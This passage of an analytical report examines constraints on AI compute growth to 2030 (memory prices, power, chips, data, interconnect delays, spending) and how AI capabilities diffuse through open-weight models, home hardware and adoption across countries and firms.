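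Margins can widen as well as shrink. Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, reported a record operating profit of about $80 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

### Memory is slow and has become expensive

Between 2010 and 2023, the memory capacity of AI chips doubled about every 4 years and the speed at which they read from memory doubled about every 4.1 years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Over ten years at those rates, arithmetic becomes 20 times faster but reading from memory only 5.4 times faster.

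The H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. If a model stores each parameter in two bytes, the chip can do about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one parameter, but writing a token for one user takes only two FLOP per parameter. The chip therefore has to serve about 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. After another decade of the old trends, a chip would need to serve about 1,100 users at once, and each user's conversation also takes up memory.

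Memory has improved faster since then. A GB300 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second, 2.4 times as many as an H100 did about three years earlier. At that rate, reading speed doubles roughly every 2.4 years. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Slow memory has not recently limited the world's capacity to run models.

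The price of memory is a more urgent problem. TechRadar, citing the firm Counterpoint Research, reports that worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4%. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts the total at more than $192 billion. DRAM used to cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now costs about $2. The contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

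AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is faster and more expensive than ordinary memory. The firm TrendForce expects the newest version of HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, 288 gigabytes, the amount in a GB300, would cost $6,900 to $12,700.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects total spending to rise by 98% and then by 50%. Together these figures imply the following, with total spending in 2025 set to 100:

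| Year | Total spending | Memory and storage | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027 while total spending grew by half. The forecast dates from August and depends on prices that buyers have not yet paid, so the exact shares are unreliable. But if the forecast is roughly right, computing per dollar will grow more slowly than 49% a year for a while. The 49% figure is based on sales up to the end of 2025, so it misses most of the rise in memory prices.

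The shortage is unlikely to be permanent. Server DRAM peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, and memory became much cheaper before the current rise. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that prices will rise another 8% to 31% during 2027, much more slowly than in 2026, while Counterpoint expects them to stabilise around mid-2027. Neither expects prices to fall soon, and memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028.

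High memory prices are a bigger obstacle to cheap computing than to large models. Enough HBM to store 100 trillion parameters at 4 bits each would cost $1.2 to $2.2 million at TrendForce's 2027 prices. A company that can afford to train such a model can also afford the memory to store it.

### How large a training run could be by 2030

The size of the largest models depends on how much computing one developer can bring to a single training run. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, tested whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

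| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. By Chinchilla's ratio, that is enough to train a dense model with 41 trillion parameters. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters needs six times as much, 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is near the top of the range that electricity supply would allow and above the middle estimate for chips. A model of the same size that uses only 3% of its parameters at a time needs about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even with Nesov's high estimate of its training text. This is about a fifteenth of what Epoch AI thought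 feasible.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025, puts the largest training run of 2030 slightly lower, at about 10²⁹ FLOP. This figure extends current trends and is not a new estimate of the maximum. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in December 2026, it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2030 and 2 × 10²⁹ that autumn. Both are still possible, but only if growth does not slow.

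### Electricity

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected the chips of 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, the switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is enough for roughly six million American homes.

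The estimate depends on how long training lasts. Training Llama 3.1 took 72 days, and *AI in 2030* reports signs that frontier training runs have settled at about two months. If runs don't get longer, the same computation needs about 17 gigawatts. The newer report itself projects about 10 gigawatts by 2030, based on past growth in power use.

On the 2024 assumptions, a dense model of 100 trillion parameters would need about 34 gigawatts. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips in its data would draw just over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of their servers and data centres. The model with 3% of its parameters active would need less than half a gigawatt.

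The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. Epoch AI projects that AI will use 1.2% of global electricity by 2030, or 2.4% if its power use doubles every year, based on International Energy Agency figures for total demand. Delivering gigawatts to one place on time is harder. New American transmission lines take about ten years to complete, power plants have recently waited five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive.

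Developers can solve part of this problem by spending more. They can build gas or solar plants next to a data centre in under two years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030. Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* points out that inference, which accounts for roughly a third of AI's power use, is even easier to spread out.

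Construction time is another constraint. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time for very large sites at one to three years. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, slower than the fivefold annual trend in training compute. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% of peak speed, it could train the sparse 100-trillion-parameter model in about three and a half months, but the dense one would take 26 years.

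### Chips and packaging

A finished AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC joins them with a packaging process called CoWoS. In 2024, Epoch AI considered CoWoS packaging and the supply of HBM the main limits on chip production. It expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and the speed of each chip by 44% a year. The computing power sold annually would then grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 each year.

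The actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or to a pause before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. So far manufacturers have expanded about as fast as the forecast required.

Advanced chip packaging has become scarce. TSMC was considering a 20% price rise for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, in October 2026, and packaging equipment took eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Wafers have become scarce as well. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the year's H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for the process that makes them. By August 2026, 董 reported, Apple and NVIDIA had booked nearly all of TSMC's 2nm and 3nm production.

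A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 127 million H100s running for nine months at 40% of peak speed. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. Closing that gap would require new factories, and analysts expect TSMC to raise its investment from $52–56 billion in 2026 to $90 billion in 2028. The sparse model would need only about 1.4 million H100s for the same period, so chip supply does not rule it out.

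### Text to learn from

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what counts. A dense 100-trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 trillion training tokens at Chinchilla's ratio. Much of the web is also too low in quality to use. Filtering removed about 85% of the text collected for FineWeb, a public dataset. Equally strict filtering of the whole web would leave about 75 trillion tokens. Training the dense model would then take about 27 passes over that text, and training the sparse model, which needs 720 trillion tokens, would take about 10.

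*AI in 2030* expects frontier developers to use up public human text before 2030, and possibly before 2027. They could also train on the internet's roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens for each image or second of video, these would add about 440 trillion tokens. Plausible values range from 2 to 290 tokens, so the total could be between 40 trillion and 5,800 trillion. Nobody knows how much a model learns about language or reasoning from images and video.

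The other option is synthetic data, text that AI models write for training. It works best where a computer can check the answer. For example, a model can write a hundred solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep those that pass the tests. To train its R1 model to reason, DeepSeek reportedly turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems into trillions of tokens of practice.

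For general text, Epoch AI estimated that synthetic data would about double the cost of training. Suppose a new model is to use ten times as much training compute as the model that writes its data, and so has √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. To produce text good enough for the new model, the old one has to reason at length, which takes ten times the usual computation. The costs per token, for each parameter of the old model, are:

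- writing the token = 2 FLOP × 10 = 20 FLOP
- training the new model on it = 6 FLOP × 3.2 ≈ 19 FLOP

As of 2024, no developer had shown that model-generated text works for the main stage of training. Models that learn mostly from other models' text can also lose variety and get worse (model collapse). Data is therefore the most uncertain of the limits, and Epoch AI's wide range reflects this. A shortage of human text will probably make very large models more expensive before it makes them impossible.

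### Delays between chips

Adding more chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely. A model processes text in layers, and each layer needs the results of the previous one. Developers also train on batches of perhaps 60 million tokens, and have to adjust the parameters after each batch before they start the next.

In a very large cluster, sending results between chips takes at least about 400 microseconds per layer for each batch. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameter count, as Epoch AI assumes, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters has about 800. Its minimum training time is:

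- time per batch = 800 × 400 microseconds = 0.32 seconds
- number of batches = 2,000 trillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 33 million
- total = 33 million × 0.32 seconds ≈ 4 months

Four months is acceptable, so delays alone would not prevent the run. Spreading the work across the United States would add more delay. Signals would need about 0.11 seconds per batch to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, or six weeks over the whole run. Exchanging the adjustments for all the parameters would add another one to five months on the links that Epoch AI expects by 2030, unless the chips keep calculating during the exchange.

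Training becomes inefficient well before it becomes impossible. To finish a larger run in the same time, developers divide each calculation among more chips. Each chip then handles a smaller piece and spends more of its time moving data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, three-month runs become inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The sparse model would need slightly less than this, and the dense one 60 times as much. Longer runs, larger batches and servers that connect more chips directly would all raise the threshold.

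### Money and the total supply of computing

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, the cost of training frontier models about 3.5-fold, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter about 2.5-fold. A developer can increase its compute faster than the total supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply, but only until it has all of it.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, their share would grow by a third each year. It would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, then pass 100% during the sixth year.

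The same reasoning applies to a single training run. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it was under way. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that the largest run could use about 26%, because companies divide the chips among themselves and also need them to serve users. If the computing power used by the largest run grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 26% in early 2029. No known run has kept up with the fivefold trend, so the date would be later. Once runs reach the maximum share, training compute can grow only as fast as supply.

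Supply is also limited, because its growth depends on spending. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so increasing computing 2.5-fold each year requires spending to grow by 68% a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. At 68% growth, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029 and reach about $8 trillion in 2030. If supply quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's computing did up to 2025, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output.

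Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Revenue so far gives investors some reason to hope. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. But one company's growth from a small base can't show that the whole economy will pay for trillions of dollars of chips each year.

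The cost of a 100-trillion-parameter model again depends on how many of its parameters are active. *AI in 2030* estimates that the computers for a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion in 2030. At the same price and run length, the dense model would need $2.4 trillion of hardware and the sparse one about $26 billion. A company that already spends close to $40 billion a year on computing could afford the sparse model.

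AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. A lower share price means that investors expect smaller profits or want a higher return for the risk, and companies raise less money from each new share they sell. This matters more than it did a few years ago because the largest cloud companies now spend most of their operating profits on data centres, so faster growth depends increasingly on outside money. But companies still have the money they have already raised and their contracts for chips, and a fall in share prices isn't evidence that larger models have stopped improving. The latest spending figures cover only July to September, so they don't show whether companies have since cut their plans.

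### Deliberate limits

People can also decide to slow or stop training. A developer can pause it after a safety problem, a court can order it to stop, and a government can restrict the largest runs. These decisions can't be predicted from a trend line, and they could take effect within days, whereas shortages of chips or power build up over years. *AI in 2030* counts tight regulation and changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

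The dates in this table assume that demand for AI keeps growing and that no such decision is made in the meantime. The last column gives the confidence in each date, not in whether the limit exists.

| Limit | Trend it threatens | When it matters | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per transistor | Cheaper computing | Already slowing progress | Medium |
| Memory prices | Cheaper computing | 2026 to at least 2027 | High for 2027, low after that |
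| Shorter numbers | Cheaper computing | Gains end around 2030 | Medium |
| Suppliers' margins | Cheaper computing | Any time, as a single gain or loss | Low |
| Energy use of silicon chips | Cheaper computing | About 2039 or later | Low |
| Memory speed | Both | Already affects chip design | Medium |
| Human text | Larger models | 2027 to 2030 | Medium |
| Electricity at one site | Larger models | By 2030, for runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP | Medium |
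| Packaging, HBM and wafers | Larger models | Tight now, decisive around 2030 | Medium |
| Delays between chips | Larger models | After 2030 for most designs | Medium |
| Total supply and money | Larger models | About 2029 to 2031 | Medium |
| Pauses, courts and regulation | Larger models | Any time | Very low |

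## Testing the step from cheap computing to AI everywhere

Cheaper computing and larger models could both continue without AI ending up everywhere. "Everywhere" also has several meanings, and each needs its own measure.

| What "everywhere" could mean | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI | Share of people who use an AI product in a given week | One question counts as much as a full day's work |
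| Firms use AI | Share of firms that use AI in their business | One small trial can count |
| Models run on personal devices | Months by which the best model on a home computer trails the best model available | Developers can tune small models to the tests |
| Many organisations can train or alter models | Cost of training to a given standard, and who holds the computing power | Leaves out those who download a finished model |

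### How cheaper computing spreads an ability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out how falling costs change who can train a model. They treat training as two conversions. Money buys computation, and computation produces performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ stands for hardware price-performance and *f*ₐ for algorithmic efficiency. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Developers can also get more performance for a given budget, which helps the richest developers too (the performance effect).

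The effect on access can be large. Training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls fourfold a year. That is about the combined effect of 49% more computing per dollar and a 2.8-fold gain from algorithms each year. Suppose also that training a model with an ability no model has yet would cost $4 billion today.

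| Developer | Yearly budget | Years until it can afford the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 billion | 1.0 |
| Mid-sized company | $10 million | 4.3 |
| University group | $100,000 | 7.6 |

By the time the company gets there, the laboratory's $1 billion buys a training run that would cost $400 billion today. The delay between two developers depends only on their budgets and the speed of progress:

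years behind = ln(ratio of budgets) / ln(factor by which costs fall each year)

The laboratory has 100 times the company's budget, so the company is always 3.3 years behind. If costs fell tenfold a year, the delay would shrink to two years. But the amount that leading developers spend to train a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If the laboratory's budget grows at that rate and the company's stays the same, the company will need another six years to match an ability that the laboratory reaches three years from now. Cheaper training therefore lets more developers reach each ability, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the delay.

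The gap closes where better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else caught up. The opposite happens where people use AI against each other. Pilz and colleagues give lawsuits and financial trading as examples, because a slightly better model can win most of the time. Bremmer and Suleyman imagine AI systems on both sides of a courtroom. Even if everyone had cheap AI, whoever could pay for the best system would still have an advantage there.

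The calculation assumes that developers can use only models they train themselves. In practice, most people use models that someone else trained, either by paying for access to the developer's servers or by downloading open-weight models. Both are much faster than waiting for training costs to fall.

### Open models and the GPT-3 claim

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman offered one piece of evidence that abilities spread this way. They wrote that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size. They did not name any of these models, but since GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, each would have had fewer than about 2.9 billion.

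One model that fits the claim is Flan-T5-XL, which Google released in October 2022 with about 3 billion parameters. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022) reports that it scored 52.4% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. But Google had trained it on a large collection of questions and instructions, which helps more with a multiple-choice exam than with open-ended writing. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison and found that Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size, beat GPT-3 on most tests. The claim is therefore right on at least one well-known test, but a thirteenth is a safer figure for general ability in early 2023.

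They also wrote that the small models were "60 times cheaper to run" and "entirely free". The first claim is about right for the arithmetic in a dense model. The second is true only of the model file, because whoever runs the model still pays for inference.

They expected open versions of later models to appear "just two or three years" after the leading laboratories' originals, but the delay has been only months.

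### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to calculate how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

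The lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so it is shortest when measured at launch. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

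Different tests can give very different lags for the same model. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, a lag of 71 days. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a lag of about seven months.

A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have never seen, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. The longer lag is probably the better guide for unfamiliar work.

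The lag is also longer for some dangerous skills. Barry compared models' hacking abilities for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Pilz and colleagues argue that the time available to prepare defences is the gap between a leading developer discovering a dangerous ability and others obtaining it. Barry's result suggests that this gap is about half a year for hacking.

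| Comparison with the best closed models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, average (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight model, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Best open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
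| Best open-weight model at hacking (Barry) | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures leave out companies' unreleased models, so they underestimate the gap in technology. The omission matters less when estimating what the public can use.

### What runs on a home computer

Most of the leading open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In 2025, Epoch AI tested what people could run on one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming chip that then cost under $2,500. Its 32 gigabytes of memory must hold the parameters, the numbers stored for the conversation and some supporting software. At about 4 bits per parameter and with a conversation of 8,000 tokens, there is room for roughly 40 billion parameters. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens needs more memory for the conversation, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion.

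The best models within the 40-billion-parameter limit trailed the frontier by 6 to 7.5 months on two benchmarks and on an index that includes both. When people compared answers and voted for the one they preferred, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer still, because developers often tune small models to particular tests.

Small models have quickly become better at answering ordinary questions, which are easier than frontier benchmarks. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* that the best local model equalled or beat a frontier model on 23.2% of queries in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, citing *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). Useful work per watt rose 5.3-fold over the same period, with better models contributing a 3.1-fold gain and better chips a 1.7-fold gain. Better models therefore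 did more than cheaper or faster hardware to bring AI to personal devices.

Tunguz, an investor, also gives a figure of 89% for 2026. This figure does not continue the same trend, because it assumes that another program picks the most suitable local model for each query. Both figures cover everyday chat and reasoning queries, which are often too easy to show whether a small model is worse than a large one.

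The difference is clearer on longer tasks. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes two years of running models at home on two used graphics chips that cost him £1,500. His best local model is stronger than any version of ChatGPT from before 2025, and he thinks it could do about 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents. But he can't tell in advance which 70%, so he avoids it for urgent or important work. He now pays for open-weight models that run in data centres, at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the leading closed models.

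### Free to download, expensive to run

Kimi K3 shows how growing model sizes can work against falling prices. Anyone may download it, but its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, explains that the number format adds a shared scaling factor for each block of parameters, and a user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, adds that Moonshot did not compress every parameter to 4 bits.

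吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. But the model's other parameters still take up memory. 爱范儿 (2026) calculates in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* that holding the weights alone would take 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Even then, the links between the machines would be too slow to run the model well.

Computer makers have started selling machines designed for local AI. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that the best versions have 128 gigabytes of memory. K3 needs 12 times as much. If memory in home computers doubled every four years, as memory in AI chips did between 2010 and 2023, one machine could hold K3 in about 14 years. Chinese open-weight models have recently more than doubled in size each year, so the largest of them are outgrowing the memory in home computers.

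People can still run smaller models, but only if someone makes them. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, most people who ran it at home used distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the full model. Moonshot published no such small versions of K3.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that the hardware costs about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million, and draws 45 kilowatts. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on only 16 chips. Moonshot itself charges $15 per million output tokens, so $2.4 million buys 160 billion tokens, enough to generate 100 tokens per second continuously for about 50 years.

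Large models therefore spread mainly through shared data centres, where thousands of users split the cost of the memory. Cheaper computing lowers the price of that access and makes small models more useful at home. Larger models slow the spread of the best AI to personal devices and leave more users dependent on companies that own or rent many chips.

Those companies can run short of chips. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to a headline that accompanies 吕's article.

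### Who uses AI

Far more people use AI than run it themselves. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. According to Altman, ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million in October 2025. These numbers support the claim that AI is spreading quickly among people, but they don't show how much each person uses it or for what.

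AI use differs widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that about 25% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the "Global South". The gap grew by almost a percentage point in six months, although AI was getting cheaper everywhere.

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2025) found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania. Firms in both countries can buy access to largely the same models at about the same prices, so the price of computing explains little of that eightfold difference.

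Software developers are far ahead of the average firm in using AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey in which 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. These percentages don't measure adoption, because the breakdown includes only developers who used at least one kind. The survey is more useful for distinguishing between trying a model and relying on it. Developers who used open models were 12 percentage points less likely to have put them into a finished product than those who used closed ones.

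The survey also asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulties | 12% |

Developers named computing costs more often than any other problem, but the margin was small and just over a quarter named them. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost about as often as those who still used them, but were more likely to complain about the work of running the models. Cheaper chips would help with one of several problems, and the others need better tools or more skilled staff.

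### Why spending rises as prices fall

If AI gets cheaper, one might expect the world to spend less on it. Spending depends on both price and use:

total spending = price per unit × units bought

If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half. Spending rises whenever a 1% fall in price increases use by more than 1%. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

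Spending on AI has risen in this way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the price of computing had also fallen by a third, OpenAI could buy 4.5 times as much computing as in 2025. But chip rents rose during 2026, so it probably got less than that.

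The pattern fits the Jevons effect but doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth in use. Models also improved, and people buy more of a better product even at the same price. Only about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. The rest went to research and training, which the company pays for in the hope of future sales. To measure the effect of price alone, researchers would need cases where a model's price changed but its quality didn't.

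The use of open models is some evidence that buyers care about price. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, were open-weight. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. But many people still pay for the best closed model. The newsletter Interconnects explains that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described.

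### Who holds the computing power

While use has spread to over a billion people, a few companies hold much of the computing power. Epoch AI estimated how much five leading American developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 chips:

| Developer | Computing power (equivalent number of H100s) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
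| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the about 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the companies that own the chips share control with those that use them.

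OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, much faster than the price of computing fell. A university with a fixed budget can buy more computing each year and still have a smaller share of the total. By this measure, cheap computing has not made frontier training more widely available.

Altering an existing model is much easier than training a new one, and open weights let people do it without the developer's permission. But Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, others can adapt these models but can't fully reproduce them. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from China. Most countries still depend on models from developers in the United States or China, as Bremmer and Suleyman expected.

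### Other causes and barriers

Many people first use AI because it is free. Cheaper computing affects people on a free plan only by changing what the company can afford to give them, such as a better model or a higher daily limit. The company may also offer free use to attract customers from rivals, and it can withdraw the offer. Prices for paying customers can rise too. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold.

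Trust can help or hinder the spread of AI. Hegghammer, who studies extremist material, wanted a local model partly to avoid sending sensitive files to a company. In Mozilla's survey, 39% of developers in South Asia named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty, more than twice the share in Greater China. Cheaper computing eases these concerns only if it makes private use affordable.

Regulation can slow adoption or restrict which models are available. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that governments can do little once a model is trained, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Their argument largely holds for small models. A model as large as K3 usually runs in a data centre, which a government can inspect, and it can order the operator to stop. But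 16 chips are easy to rent abroad, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Some uses are also too small to attract a company, even when computing is cheap. The Māori language has almost no commercial market, so a New Zealand broadcaster has been building its own speech models.

Finally, people without an internet connection can't use online AI. The International Telecommunication Union's *Facts and Figures 2025* estimates that 2.2 billion people were still offline that year. Small models that run on a phone without a signal can reach some of them. Farmers in East Africa already use one to diagnose disease in cassava leaves.
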